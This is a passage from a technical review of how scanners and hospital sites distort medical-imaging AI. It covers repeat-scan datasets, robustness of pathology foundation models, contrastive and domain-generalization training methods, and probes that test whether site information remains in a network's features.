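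In *AdvDINO*, Su, Harary and colleagues (2026) add an adversary earlier, while the foundation model is learning from unlabelled images. They used 5.46 million image tiles of lung cancer tissue stained with fluorescent markers, and aimed to reduce features specific to individual slides. The resulting features predicted survival well, and the improvement in robustness extended to a set of breast cancer patients. Developers have no diagnoses at this stage, so they can't condition the adversary on disease. Each slide normally comes from one patient, so an adversary that removed everything specific to a slide would also remove the differences between patients' tumours.

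## What do repeat scans on different machines add?

Scanning one slide on several machines keeps the tumour, stain and glass the same, so any consistent difference between the images comes from the machine. A site label can't isolate the scanner's effect, because hospitals also differ in their patients and in how they prepare and label samples. For MRI, researchers scan the same volunteers, known as *travelling subjects*, at several centres.

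Repeat scans also need far fewer people than scans of separate groups. Suppose that cortical thickness varies between people with a standard deviation of 0.15 mm, and that repeated measurements of one person vary by 0.03 mm. If the same 15 people are scanned on two scanners, the standard error of the estimated difference between the scanners is 0.03 × √(2/15) = 0.011 mm. With a separate group of 15 people on each scanner, the standard error is 0.056 mm. Separate groups would need 390 people per scanner to match the precision of the repeat scans, and the two groups would still have to be alike in age and health.

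In training, repeat scans remove the need for the balanced subsets that adversarial unlearning often requires. Each scanner images the same patients, so disease is equally common on every scanner and signs of it don't help identify which one was used. Developers also don't need to know the diagnoses.

### The collections and what they leave out

Most of the collections described here consist of tissue slides, which can be scanned on many machines without harming anyone. *Registered multi-device/staining histology image dataset for domain-agnostic machine learning models* (Ochi, Komura and colleagues, 2024) introduced PLISM, made from tissue at the University of Tokyo Hospital. A second public set, SCORPION, appears in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues, 2026).

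Other teams assembled their own sets of repeat scans. *Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts Undermine the Robustness of Pathology Foundation Models* (Thiringer, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) used breast cancer slides from one Stockholm hospital. *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues, 2025) used lung cancer slides. *Enabling clinical use of foundation models for computational pathology* (Henriksen, Skrede and colleagues, 2026) used the largest set, bowel cancer slides from a British drug trial.

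| Collection | Tissue | Scanners | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLISM | 13 slides, each with 46 kinds of tissue and its own stain | 7 | 91 whole slides |
| SCORPION | 480 samples | 5 | 2,400 patches |
| Thiringer and colleagues | 384 slides | 5, two of the same model | 1,920 whole slides |
| Carloni and colleagues | 323 specimens | 6, one at two magnifications | 2,261 whole slides |
| Henriksen and colleagues, test set | Slides from about 2,900 patients | 5 | About 13,600 whole slides |

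Repeat scans of people are harder to collect. The diffusion MRI data that Moyer and colleagues used covered only 15 people on two scanners. Volunteers have to travel, and their bodies can change between visits. A second radiograph or CT scan also means more radiation, although software can produce a matched pair from one CT scan by reconstructing it with two kernels.

None of these collections shows how hospitals differ in referral or labelling, and a matched set has the same patients on every scanner by design. A network trained on them to ignore the scanner could still recognise a cancer hospital by its patients. Re-scanned slides usually leave out differences between laboratories too, because staining happens before scanning. PLISM varies the stain, but each stain needs a fresh slice of tissue. Neighbouring slices contain slightly different cells, and the typical alignment error between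 them was 43 micrometres, a few cell widths. For two of the 13 stains, the tissue stayed in the dye for about 24 hours, which is impractical in a clinic.

### How much the scanner changes the result

Thiringer and colleagues tested 13 pathology foundation models and a network trained on everyday photographs. They trained small classifiers on each network's frozen features to predict tumour grade and three markers that doctors routinely test for in breast cancer. The training slides came from The Cancer Genome Atlas, and the researchers then applied the classifiers to the Stockholm slides.

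The AUC was broadly similar on all five scanners, though grading tended to be worse on the one with lower magnification. But for most pairs of scanners, the probabilities differed systematically between two scans of the same slide.

For example, suppose switching from one scanner to another adds 1 to a classifier's log-odds of disease for every patient. A probability of 40% becomes 64%, so a clinic with a threshold of 50% would flag that patient only on the second scanner, even though the AUC is the same on both. Both scanners imaged the same people, so at least one scanner's average probability must differ from the share of them who have the disease.

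The scanner also affected the classifiers' yes-or-no decisions. Agreement between the five scanners ranged from about 0.4 to 0.85, depending on the foundation model and the task, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

The two scanners of the same make and model served as a check. With every foundation model, a slide's closest match on the other scanner was nearly always the same slide. Between a Grundium and a Philips scanner, the closest match was the same slide 81.8% of the time with CONCHv1.5, which was trained on images and text together, but 25.8% with Phikon-v2. Larger and newer models were not consistently more robust, and the most robust ones were not the most accurate at the medical tasks.

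A small distance between the features of two scans of the same slide can be misleading. The network trained on photographs had the smallest distances, but only because it gave every slide similar features. It was poor at finding the matching slide and at predicting the markers.

Carloni and colleagues studied classifiers that predict a mutation in the EGFR gene from lung cancer slides. For each specimen, they divided the standard deviation of the classifier's raw scores across six scanners by the size of the average score. The mean ratio was between 0.324 and 0.450 for the five foundation models they tested. The ratio is hard to interpret because it also depends on how far the scores are from zero. Scores of 0.1 and 0.3 from two scanners give a ratio of 0.5, while scores of 2.1 and 2.3 give about 0.05, although both pairs differ by 0.2.

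In the bowel cancer study, Henriksen and colleagues trained classifiers to predict whether a patient would have a good or a poor outcome, then compared the predictions for different images from the same patient. Some pairs showed one slide scanned on two scanners, and others showed two slices of the tumour prepared by different laboratories. Depending on the foundation model, the two predictions agreed for 75% to 91% of patients. The scanners' signatures were also very consistent across trials. A simple classifier trained to recognise the five scanners from one trial's slides was right at least 98.6% of the time on another's.

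### Pulling matched scans together

ScanGen, the remedy that Carloni and colleagues propose, is a *contrastive loss*, which pulls some images' features together and pushes others apart. A small network *h* sits between the frozen foundation model and the classifier. For specimens *m* and *n* and scanners *s* and *t*, the loss is

L = (1 − α) d(h(x_ms), h(x_mt))² + α [max(0, r − d(h(x_ms), h(x_ns)))]²

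Here x_ms denotes the foundation model's features for specimen *m* on scanner *s*. The distance *d* is 0 when two sets of features point in the same direction and grows with the angle between them. The left-hand part of the loss pulls together two scans of the same specimen, and the right-hand part pushes apart scans of different specimens from the same scanner until their distance is at least *r*. Without the right-hand part, the network could minimize the loss by giving every image the same features.

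For example, take α = 0.2 and r = 1. If two scans of one specimen are 0.3 apart and scans of two specimens on one scanner are 0.2 apart, the loss is 0.8 × 0.09 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.20. If training changes those distances to 0.1 and 0.6, the loss falls to 0.04.

The team applied this loss to 54 of their specimens while training the classifier to predict EGFR mutations from 1,144 public slides. They then tested the classifier on 224 other specimens.

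| Foundation model | Variation between scanners | AUC for EGFR mutation |
|---|---|---|
| Phikon | 0.389 → 0.121 | 0.738 → 0.768 |
| Virchow | 0.443 → 0.206 | 0.744 → 0.758 |
| H-Optimus-0 | 0.324 → 0.215 | 0.821 → 0.835 |
| UNI | 0.401 → 0.318 | 0.733 → 0.744 |
| Prov-GigaPath | 0.450 → 0.414 | 0.736 → 0.770 |

The scanner's influence fell for every model, though hardly at all for Prov-GigaPath. The gains in AUC are small for a test of this size, but they suggest that the loss did not remove information the classifier needed.

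All six test scanners had also supplied training images. When the team trained on images from only three scanners, agreement across all six still improved by 27%, and the benefit levelled off at five. Varied scanners helped most, and two Leica models were the pair that appeared most often in the worst combinations. These tests mixed familiar scanners with new ones, so they don't separately measure performance on scanners the network had never seen.

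Henriksen and colleagues added a second penalty, on the squared difference between the classifier's final scores for two scans of the same slide. With both penalties, agreement between images of the same patient rose above 93% for six of the eight foundation models. Survival predictions also improved for seven. In a second task, predicting whether early bowel cancer had spread to the lymph nodes, agreement rose from 80% to 97% and the AUC from 0.63 to 0.73 with Virchow2 as the foundation model.

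The penalty on scores accounted for most of the gain in consistency, and the contrastive loss on its own gave modest and uneven results. If a small scanner difference remains in the features and helps predict the training labels, later layers can amplify it. *Mind the Gap* (2022), an earlier study of tumour outlining, similarly found that pre-training on matched scans brought the features closer together but did not close the gap in performance between scanners. This may be because the network's skip connections carried scanner information past the matched features.

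A classifier that gives every patient the same score is perfectly consistent but useless. A small weight on the two penalties improved both consistency and accuracy, but very large weights reduced accuracy. The best weight ranged from 7.5 to 150, depending on the foundation model and the task, so developers need separate data to choose it.

The survival classifiers were trained on images from two scanners, and the test added three more. Those three weren't completely new, because the team had used them to choose the weights. The test also included a second slide from each patient, stained in Britain and scanned on machines that weren't used for training or tuning. Adding these slides makes the test stronger than one with only re-scanned slides, because the laboratory changed as well as the scanner.

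### Adjusting the foundation model itself

These remedies leave the foundation model unchanged, so developers have to repeat them for every new task. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (November 2026) introduced SPECTRA, which instead adjusts the foundation model once, using PLISM and no diagnoses.

Write a_i for the features of tissue location *i* under one combination of scanner and stain, and b_j for those of location *j* under another. In its basic form, the loss for location *i* is

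L_i = −log [exp(sim(a_i, b_i)/τ) / Σ_j exp(sim(a_i, b_j)/τ)]

where sim measures how closely two sets of features point in the same direction, and τ, set to 0.07, controls how strongly the loss punishes near misses. The loss is low when the model can pick out the matching piece of tissue from 900 candidates. All 900 come from the same scanner and stain, so recognising the scanner is no help.

The researchers trained small additions to seven foundation models, amounting to less than 5% of each model's size. They measured the result with the robustness index of Kömen and colleagues, which is high when similar features indicate the same type of tissue rather than the same medical centre. The index rose by between 0.048 and 0.366. Six of the seven models ended between 0.888 and 0.909, while Phikon-v2, which started lowest, rose from 0.470 to 0.836. PLISM comes from a single hospital, so the gains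 suggest that scanner and stain account for much of the difference between centres' slides. The researchers also used the index to decide when to stop training, so the gains are somewhat overstated.

They had held back two scanners and three stains from training. When only the scanner differed, the adjusted models found the matching tissue among 256 candidates more than 99% of the time, compared with 75% to 98% before adjustment. The same tissue locations had appeared in training, so this tested the models on new scanners but familiar tissue.

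Performance improved slightly on most medical tasks. The average AUC over 38 slide-classification tasks rose by 0.009 to 0.038, and predictions of gene activity also improved a little on average. But on one benchmark from The Cancer Genome Atlas, scores fell in 20 of 21 comparisons, by an average of 5 percentage points. In that archive, each site code goes with one type of cancer, so a model that can no longer recognise the site may have lost a shortcut. It may also have lost useful biological information, and the results don't show which. Testing the models on the same cancers from other hospitals would help distinguish these explanations. Calibration became worse for four of the seven models.

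Filiot and colleagues fine-tuned ten foundation models in July 2026. The average robustness index rose from 0.72 to 0.87, and the average score on 63 slide-level tasks rose from 54.9 to 56.6. Before fine-tuning, the features that Phikon-v2, one of the ten, produced for lymph-node tissue from five Dutch centres grouped by centre, except that three centres with the same scanner model formed a single group. Afterwards, the features grouped by whether the tissue contained cancer. None of these centres had contributed to the fine-tuning.

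The paper reports no trade-off between robustness and performance, and most of its averages support this. However, calibration error rose for five of the ten models, and one model, H0-mini, did slightly worse overall on a benchmark of small image patches. The company behind the work released two of the adjusted models but not the training method or data, so other researchers can't repeat the procedure.

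Another approach corrects the features without changing the model. In *One-Slide Calibration of Pathology Foundation Models*, Hou and Huang (2026) use matched scans to learn how a scanner shifts features. They then estimate the shift for a region of interest from other regions of the same new slide. This reduced the distance between matched features by 16.3% to 38.5% on SCORPION. Using regions from the same slide helped even for scanners left out of training. A smaller distance does not in itself mean a better diagnosis, as the network trained on photographs showed.

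### What a smaller copy loses

Foundation models are slow, so developers often train a small network to imitate one, a process called *distillation*. In *Distilling Pathology Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification*, Gao, Kwon and Ramirez (2026) tested whether the small network keeps the large one's robustness to new scanners. They trained networks to recognise dividing cells in breast cancer, using 50 cases from each of three scanners and leaving one scanner out of training at a time. Each scanner's cases came from different patients rather than repeat scans of the same tissue, so some of the drop in performance on a new scanner may come from differences in the tissue.

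The table gives F1 scores on the new scanner for two small networks trained to imitate H-Optimus-0. F1 combines the share of dividing cells that a network finds with the share of its positive results that are correct.

| Training or correction | ResNet-18 | ConvNeXt-T |
|---|---|---|
| Expert labels only, no imitation | 0.711 | 0.736 |
| Imitation | 0.725 | 0.765 |
| Imitation, then one correction to all scores | 0.762 | 0.801 |
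| Imitation, then retraining on unlabelled images from the new scanner | 0.788 | 0.805 |
| The foundation model itself | 0.814 | 0.814 |

Imitation improved ResNet-18's ranking of cells but hardly changed its F1 score, because the cell scores had shifted on the new scanner and the old threshold no longer suited them. The correction adds a single number to every cell score, chosen so that ResNet-18's probabilities agree as closely as possible with the foundation model's on unlabelled images from the new scanner. With five images, the F1 score came within 0.005 of that from a threshold chosen with expert labels. The correction depends on the foundation model having a good threshold itself, and it barely helped when that model was UNI.

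With retraining, ConvNeXt-T recovered 86% to 99% of the foundation model's advantage over a small network trained without it. ConvNeXt-T classified cells 62 to 98 times faster than the foundation model, which had to run only once for each new scanner. Most of the benefit of retraining came from the new images, though the foundation model's outputs added 0.030 to ConvNeXt-T's F1 score.

Gao and colleagues also tried correcting the scores by estimating the new scanner's prevalence from the small network's output. On one scanner, 35% of the cells were dividing, but the estimates were between 4% and 9%. The scanner had lowered the scores, and these methods attribute lower scores to fewer dividing cells. The resulting F1 scores for ResNet-18 were 0.52 to 0.55, compared with 0.725 without correction.

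## Do other training methods that use site labels help at a new hospital?

Few developers have repeat scans, but many have ordinary images with site labels. Adversarial training is one way to use those labels. Other methods use them to change the training loss, the mix of training images or the layout of the features.

Each of them has to beat plain training, which pools the images and minimises the average error. If R_s is the average error at site *s* and each of *K* sites supplies equally many images, plain training minimises

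R = (R_1 + … + R_K) / K

### How each method uses the label

*Invariant risk minimisation* (IRM) trains directly for equal risk, in Arjovsky and colleagues' sense that one final layer *w* is the best at every site:

minimise Σ R_s(w∘Φ), where w minimises R_s(w∘Φ) at each site s

This is hard to solve exactly, so developers usually minimise an approximation with a penalty:

Σ R_s(w∘Φ) + λ Σ ‖∇_w R_s(w∘Φ)‖²

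If *w* is the best layer for a site, no small change to it can lower the error there, so its gradient is zero. Suppose two hospitals have the same pneumonia rate overall, and half the radiographs at each carry the word "PORTABLE". Of those radiographs, 40% show pneumonia at one hospital and 20% at the other. A network that relies on the word gives them all a probability of 30%. With the usual log loss, the gradient for the word's weight is ½ × (0.30 − 0.40) = −0.05 at one hospital and +0.05 at the other. Plain training adds these gradients, which sum to zero, so the weight doesn't change. IRM squares them before adding, so the penalty stays above zero until the network relies less on the word.

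*Feature matching* makes simple statistics of the features equal across sites. A method called CORAL matches the mean μ and the covariance *C*, which records how the features vary together. For two sites, the loss is

R + λ(‖μ_1 − μ_2‖² + ‖C_1 − C_2‖²)

Features with the same average and spread at both sites give the final layer little information about which site an image came from. But CORAL pushes features to be independent of site, which conflicts with diagnosis when disease rates differ between sites. In the invented example, a perfect feature that is 1 for a tumour and 0 otherwise averages 0.4 at the cancer hospital and 0.1 at the community hospital. The squared difference between these averages adds 0.09 to the penalty, although the feature contains no information about the scanners.

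*Worst-group training*, or GroupDRO, minimises the largest error in any group *g*:

minimise max over g of R_g

A network then can't make up for failing a small group by doing well on a large one. The result depends heavily on how developers define the groups. The table gives the log loss of the hypothetical classifier that scores every image 0.4 at the cancer hospital and 0.1 at the community hospital.

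| Group | Images | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer hospital, tumour | 400 | 0.92 |
| Cancer hospital, no tumour | 600 | 0.51 |
| Community hospital, tumour | 100 | 2.30 |
| Community hospital, no tumour | 900 | 0.11 |

If each group is a whole hospital, the errors are 0.67 and 0.33. A network that recognises only the site can't reduce the 0.67, because its score of 0.4 for images from the cancer hospital already matches the true tumour rate there, so this version doesn't discourage the shortcut. If the groups combine site and disease, the largest error is 2.30. Giving every image a score of 0.5 would lower that to 0.69, so ignoring the site is now better than using it.

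*Rebalancing* makes the disease equally common at each site. An image with diagnosis *y* from site *s* gets the weight

P(Y = y) / P(Y = y | S = s)

Each of the 100 tumour images from the community hospital counts 2.5 times, and each of the 400 from the cancer hospital counts 0.625 times, so each hospital has the equivalent of 250 tumours in 1,000 images. The drawback is that a few images can have a large influence on training.

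*Feature splitting* divides the features into a part z_D for the disease and a part z_S for the site:

L = L_disease(z_D) + L_site(z_S) + λ D(z_D, z_S)

The network stores site information in z_S, and the penalty *D*, which measures dependence between z_D and z_S, discourages it from storing that information in z_D as well. At a new hospital, the network uses only z_D for the diagnosis. One choice for *D* is *distance correlation*, which is high if images that are far apart in z_D tend to be far apart in z_S. Another is mutual information, which developers estimate by training an extra network to distinguish real pairs of z_D and z_S from shuffled ones.

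### When a known cue reverses

Müller and Berens tested splitting and rebalancing in the same experiments as their adversarial networks. The table again gives AUCs on test images where the link between the disease and a second attribute is the reverse of the link in the training images.

| Training | Fluid around the lungs (linked to sex) | Retinal deposits (linked to noise pattern) |
|---|---|---|
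| Ordinary | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| Rebalanced | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Split by distance correlation | 0.49 | 0.88 |
| Split by distance correlation, rebalanced | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Split by mutual information | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Split by mutual information, rebalanced | 0.84 | 0.97 |
| Split by distribution matching | 0.49 | 0.82 |
| Split by distribution matching, rebalanced | 0.77 | 0.93 |

Rebalancing with distance correlation did best. It had a clear advantage on the retinal scans but practically tied with rebalancing alone on the radiographs. Splitting by mutual information did nearly as well without rebalancing, but took 52 minutes to train on the radiographs, compared with 3 minutes for rebalancing with distance correlation.

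Distance correlation probably needs rebalancing because the penalty otherwise interferes with learning the diagnosis. If disease and sex go together in 95% of the training images, the part of the network that records disease and the part that records sex must be strongly dependent, even when the network has separated them perfectly. Rebalancing removes that dependence from the data. This reasoning doesn't explain why mutual information worked so well without rebalancing.

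The poor results of distribution matching can be explained by its penalty, which does not make z_D and z_S independent. As the paper defines it, the penalty compares the distribution of values in z_D with the distribution in z_S, but two identical copies would have the same distribution and be completely dependent. In the retinal scans, a simple classifier could predict the noise pattern from the disease part with 96% accuracy after distribution matching and rebalancing, against 84% after ordinary training. This explanation is simpler than the paper's, which suggests that the measure is sensitive to how the features are distributed.

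Müller and Berens used patient sex and an artificial noise pattern as their second attributes, so their results apply to hospitals only by analogy. They did not hold out a hospital or test IRM or worst-group training.

Fay, Reguigui and colleagues (2025), in *MIMM-X*, used the source of the data as one of the cues. They trained networks to tell people under 51 from people over 57, using slices from brain MRI scans in UK Biobank and the German National Cohort. In training, 90% of each age group came from one of the two collections, and 90% were of one sex. Their method splits the features into a part for age and a part for each cue, and penalises the mutual information between the age part and the rest. It also gives more weight to whichever task currently has the larger error, so that the easy tasks of recognising sex and source don't dominate training. The table gives accuracy in predicting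 age group.

| Training | Same links as in training | Links reversed | No links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.3% | 27.2% | 70.2% |
| Split by distance correlation | 96.2% | 41.7% | 73.4% |
| Rebalanced | 91.8% | 81.9% | 87.3% |
| MIMM-X | 84.2% | 82.8% | 82.6% |

Fay and colleagues emphasise that MIMM-X lost only 1.4 percentage points when the links reversed, but this is partly because it started lower. On the reversed test, it scored 0.9 points higher than rebalancing, a difference well within chance for 538 images. On 1,760 images without links, rebalancing scored 4.7 points higher. In two experiments on chest radiographs, with cues such as sex and age, the two methods were within 1.5 points of each other on both kinds of test.

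Fay and colleagues object to rebalancing mainly because of the resources it requires, since copying the rarer kinds of image increased the size of the training set by 224%. Weighting the images instead of copying them would avoid most of the extra resource use. Their test scans came from the same two collections, so the experiment tests a change in the link between source and age, not performance at a new hospital.

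### Tests on hospitals left out of training

Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues ran an early comparison on medical data in *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021). They trained networks on two American collections of chest radiographs, MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, and tested them on PadChest, the Spanish collection. One task was to detect eight findings at once, and the other was to detect only pneumonia.

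Every method has settings to choose, such as λ. The researchers chose them once using held-back images from the two training collections and once using images from a third American collection, from NIH. The table gives AUCs on PadChest for both. For worst-group training, they treated each collection as one group.

| Training | Eight findings, tuned on training collections | Eight findings, tuned on NIH | Pneumonia, tuned on training collections | Pneumonia, tuned on NIH |
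|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.862 | 0.845 | 0.718 | 0.697 |
| IRM | 0.857 | 0.846 | 0.711 | 0.693 |
| CORAL | 0.855 | 0.850 | 0.756 | 0.735 |
| Worst-group | 0.856 | 0.860 | 0.725 | 0.730 |
| Plain, on PadChest's own images | 0.894 | 0.894 | 0.841 | 0.841 |

No method consistently beat plain training. CORAL's lead of 0.038 for pneumonia was the most promising result, but plain training's score had a standard deviation of 0.053 across five repeats. Two other methods, IGA and MLDG, did clearly worse than plain training on both tasks. Zhang and colleagues cite results in which IRM and a version of CORAL were over 10 percentage points less accurate than plain training on Camelyon17, a benchmark of lymph-node slides.

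More recent tests have found some gains. Yesil (2026), in *AI Domain Generalization Improves Cross-Scanner Accuracy*, reports on a study in the *Journal of Imaging Informatics in Medicine* that compared six methods by leaving one group of images out of training at a time. The models graded how aggressive prostate cancers were from MRI scans in ProstateNet, a collection from many institutions. The best method, Fish, had an average AUC of 0.678 on the groups left out, compared with 0.613 for plain training. The researchers found similar improvements in classifying breast density on mammograms.

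Fish rewards a network when the gradients from different sites point in the same direction, so that updates helpful at one site also help at the others. In the "PORTABLE" example, the gradients of −0.05 and +0.05 point in opposite directions, so Fish would discourage reliance on the word. The gain on ProstateNet was statistically significant, but picking the best of six methods after the test tends to overstate that method's advantage. Yesil points out that an AUC of 0.678 is too low for a doctor to rely on.

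Simple image processing can work better than special training methods. *BreastMammo and DenseMammo* (2026) introduced two collections of mammograms and tested breast-density classifiers on two others. Histogram matching, applied only to the breast, not the black background, did significantly better than both MixStyle, which mixes the feature statistics of different images, and a method that works on image frequencies. Histogram matching was the paper's own proposal, so the researchers had more reason to tune it well than to tune the other two methods.

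For photographs of the retina, *Toward Reliable Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* reports results on three public collections, each left out of training in turn. Plain training had AUCs of only 0.664, 0.696 and 0.706, and neither MixStyle nor Mixup, which blends training images, helped consistently. *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification* compares IRM, CORAL and worst-group training under the same tuning rule, but it simulates its five centres by recolouring one pool of images. The comparison therefore covers differences in stain but not in patients, labels or referral.

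### Why the gains are small

One possible reason is that the networks trained on too few sites. The radiograph experiment had only two training collections, so IRM could penalise only cues whose meaning differed between those two. Zhang and colleagues explored this with intensive care records, predicting whether patients would die in hospital. They altered patients' recorded weight to create a link with the outcome that differed in strength across three training regions and was reversed in the test region. When they made the strengths vary more but kept their average the same, IRM's AUC rose from 0.386 to 0.557. Plain training's AUC also rose, from 0.388 to 0.556, so more varied regions did not give IRM an advantage.

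Developers may also choose the settings on the wrong patients. If the validation images come from the training hospitals, a network that uses the shortcut scores well on them, so the developer may pick the setting that does the least to remove it. In another experiment on the intensive care records, Zhang and colleagues added a copy of the outcome that was right for 80% to 100% of patients in the training regions and 10% in the test region. When they chose settings on the training regions, plain training had an AUC of 0.305 and the best special method 0.400. When they used other patients, for whom the copy was right half the time, the AUCs were 0.678 and 0.733. Changing the validation patients helped far more than changing the loss, though all these scores were below the AUC of about 0.87 that plain training reached without the added copy.

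This explanation does not fit the radiograph results well. Tuning on the NIH collection helped worst-group training slightly, but made plain training, IRM and CORAL worse on both tasks. A third hospital is useful for tuning only if it resembles the new one in relevant ways. Zhang and colleagues had designed their intensive care validation group to lie between the training and test regions.

The new hospital may also differ in ways that never occurred in training. If two training hospitals differ in their text markers, a penalty can teach the network to ignore the markers, but it has no effect on how the network responds to a third hospital's image compression. Tests by Müller and Berens and by Fay and colleagues reversed a cue that the networks had already seen, and on medical images the best methods gained between 13 and 56 percentage points in AUC or accuracy. In the PadChest test, however,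 the hospital was new, and the largest gain was 0.038.

The shortcut also differed in strength, and this may explain as much, because removing site information can help little if the network barely uses it. Pneumonia appeared in 7.4% of the MIMIC-CXR images and 2.5% of the CheXpert images. By the formula for site-only prediction, recognising the collection would give an AUC of about 0.62. In Müller and Berens's training data, the second attribute alone would give 0.95. Müller and Berens found little benefit from most remedies when the link was moderate, and Zhang and colleagues found significant gains on the intensive care records only when the false clue was extreme.

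Zhang and colleagues' comparison on PadChest also left out the most promising methods. It did not include rebalancing, and its version of worst-group training, which used whole collections as groups, does little to penalize a shortcut based on disease rates. The closest evidence on rebalancing at a new hospital comes from Zech and colleagues' artificial cohorts. The network trained with equal pneumonia rates scored highest at Indiana, though the intervals overlapped.

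### More varied data or a special loss?

Training on more kinds of scanner is the main alternative to a special loss function. The Champalimaud Foundation (2025), a research centre in Lisbon, describes a study in which networks predicted from MRI how aggressive prostate cancers were. Networks trained on one brand of scanner did worse on another. Training on all the brands made performance more reliable across them, but adding patient details did not consistently help.

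A few images from the new hospital may be even more useful, if someone can label them. On PadChest, a plain network trained on images from all four collections, including PadChest, scored 0.900 for the eight findings and 0.812 for pneumonia, both higher than any special method scored without PadChest images. For pneumonia, training on PadChest alone did better, at 0.841. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend comparing any special method with a network trained on the hospital's own data. They add that such a network may have learned the hospital's own shortcuts, so its score is not a pure measure of how well it detects disease.

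Making the training data more varied does not reliably solve the problem on its own. Compton and colleagues found that adding a hospital with a different disease rate can make a network worse. In the prostate study, more training data improved the results but did not eliminate the drop in performance between scanner types, and scans made with an endorectal coil (a receiver placed inside the patient) remained difficult. A developer who adds data from more hospitals therefore still needs site labels, at least to check and rebalance the disease rates.

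The likely benefit also depends on the kind of image. *The Impact of Scanner Domain Shift on Deep Learning Performance* (2024) found that networks almost always did worse on images from another scanner, but the drop was largest for MRI, moderate for radiographs and small for CT. Either approach may therefore have little lost performance to recover on CT.

Zhang and colleagues suggest choosing the training method according to where the network will be used. If the new hospitals closely resemble the training hospitals, plain training may be best, because shortcuts that hold at all of them still improve the network's predictions. This was the case with their unaltered intensive care records, where stronger invariance penalties lowered the score in the new region. If the network may be used anywhere in the world, they recommend training on hospitals that differ as much as possible and choosing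 the settings that work best at the hospital most like the intended one.

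## If the site can still be read from the features, has its removal failed?

After harmonising the data or training with an adversary, developers usually check the result with a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the site from a network's frozen features. The probe's accuracy is called the *residual site decodability*. A high value shows that the features fail the strictest requirement, independence from the site. But when disease rates differ between sites, the right requirement is independence within each diagnosis, and a probe can still predict the site from features that meet it. The disease classifier also may not use the site information that the probe detects.

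### How to run the probe

A fair probe takes some care:

1. Freeze the network and record its features for every image, so that training the probe can't change them.
2. Use equally many images from each site. In the pneumonia study, 73% of the images from NIH and Mount Sinai came from NIH, so a probe that always answered "NIH" would be right 73% of the time.
3. Keep all of a patient's images on the same side of the split between training and test.
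4. Train a linear probe, then a more flexible one, such as a small neural network.
5. Compare the test accuracy with chance, which is 1/K for *K* sites.

Keeping patients separate between training and test data matters because features can reveal the individual slide as well as the hospital. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (Ebbert and Della Corte, 2025) tested seven foundation models on small patches from nine prostate slides, all from one Dutch hospital. A classifier using the frozen features identified the correct slide for 81% to 90% of the patches, compared with 11% for guessing. If patches from one slide appear in both training and test data, a site probe can identify the hospital by recognising the slide.

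An accuracy of 90% means more with six sites than with two, so Rahbar rescales it:

score = (accuracy − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K)

An accuracy of 90% gives a score of 0.80 with two sites and 0.88 with six. Rahbar also repeated the main probes on 50 random splits of the brain scans, because results from a single split can be misleading. On a single split, pretrained networks beat an untrained one by at least 0.05 in five of 30 comparisons of how well their features predicted age, sex or diagnosis. When the results were averaged over the 50 splits, they did so in only one.

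### When a correct diagnosis gives the site away

Suppose a network detects pneumonia perfectly, and its features consist of a single number, 1 for patients with pneumonia and 0 for everyone else. That number contains nothing about scanners. A tester takes 1,000 images from Mount Sinai, where 34.2% show pneumonia, and 1,000 from NIH, where 1.2% do. The best rule for a probe is to answer "Mount Sinai" for every 1 and "NIH" for every 0. It is then right for 342 images from Mount Sinai and 988 from NIH, or 66.5% of the total. For any two equally sampled sites with prevalences π₁ and π₂,

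accuracy = ½ + |π₁ − π₂| / 2

The remedy is to probe for the hospital separately within each diagnosis. At both hospitals, the feature is 1 for every patient with pneumonia and 0 for every patient without it. Within either group, a probe given equal numbers of images from each hospital therefore does no better than guessing and is right half the time.

The same reasoning works for any features. Features and diagnosis together reveal at least as much about the site as the features alone, and the information in the pair divides into two parts:

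I(Φ(X); S) ≤ I(Y; S) + I(Φ(X); S | Y)

The term I(Y; S) is the information that the diagnosis alone gives about the site. It depends on the disease rates, not on the network. For Mount Sinai and NIH it is about 0.16 bits, compared with the 1 bit needed to identify the hospital every time. The term I(Φ(X); S | Y) is the information that the features give about the site among patients with the same diagnosis, and it is zero for the perfect detector. *SHORTKIT-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) defines a shortcut signal as a positive value of this term, although it looks for age, sex and race instead of hospital.

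Probing for site within a single diagnosis requires enough patients with that diagnosis at each site. NIH has only about 1,350 images with pneumonia, which limits the size of the dataset for a pneumonia probe no matter how many images Mount Sinai can supply.

Even within one diagnosis, a probe can identify the site from medical findings alone. If pneumonia affects both lungs in 60% of cases at one hospital and 30% at another, a probe can use that difference to identify the site 65% of the time. Labeling practices can have the same effect. Mount Sinai's labels counted possible pneumonia as positive, so some of its "diseased" images may show healthy lungs. A good detector's features would reflect this, which could help a probe identify the site.

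Testers can adjust for other recorded facts in the same way. When Rahbar removed the effects of age, sex and autism diagnosis from the features of brain scans, the site score stayed at 95% to 99.8% of its original value, so those three traits explain very little of it. Unrecorded differences between people at different sites, such as how much they moved during the scan, may explain some of the rest.

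### When the probe misses the site

A probe that scores at chance shows only that this probe could not predict the site from the features. The score may also be imprecise if the test set was small. With 100 test images, a probe that scores 50% could have a true accuracy of 40% or 60%.

Whether the site can be read also depends on the kind of probe. A nearest-neighbour probe assigns each image the site of the images with the most similar features. It compares all the features at once, so a site signal in five features out of 1,000 may hardly change which images are nearest. A linear probe can give those five a large weight, but it can't use a signal that lies only in how two features combine, like the pair of numbers whose signs agreed for one scanner and differed for the other.

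Some removal methods are designed to defeat one kind of probe. Rahbar used iterative null-space projection, which trains a linear classifier to predict the site, deletes the directions in the features that the classifier used, and repeats this for up to 12 rounds. A linear probe should then do badly even if the features still contain site information in another form, so only a non-linear probe can add much evidence. The deletion did no harm when the features were used to predict a single label, but it made the outlining of brain structures worse.

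Before trusting a result at chance level, a tester should confirm that the same probe can identify the site from the untreated features. The probe should also detect nothing in features that contain no signal. Cajas and colleagues ran 12 detection methods on artificial features with no signal, and three falsely detected one every time.

### Hospital signatures in tissue slides

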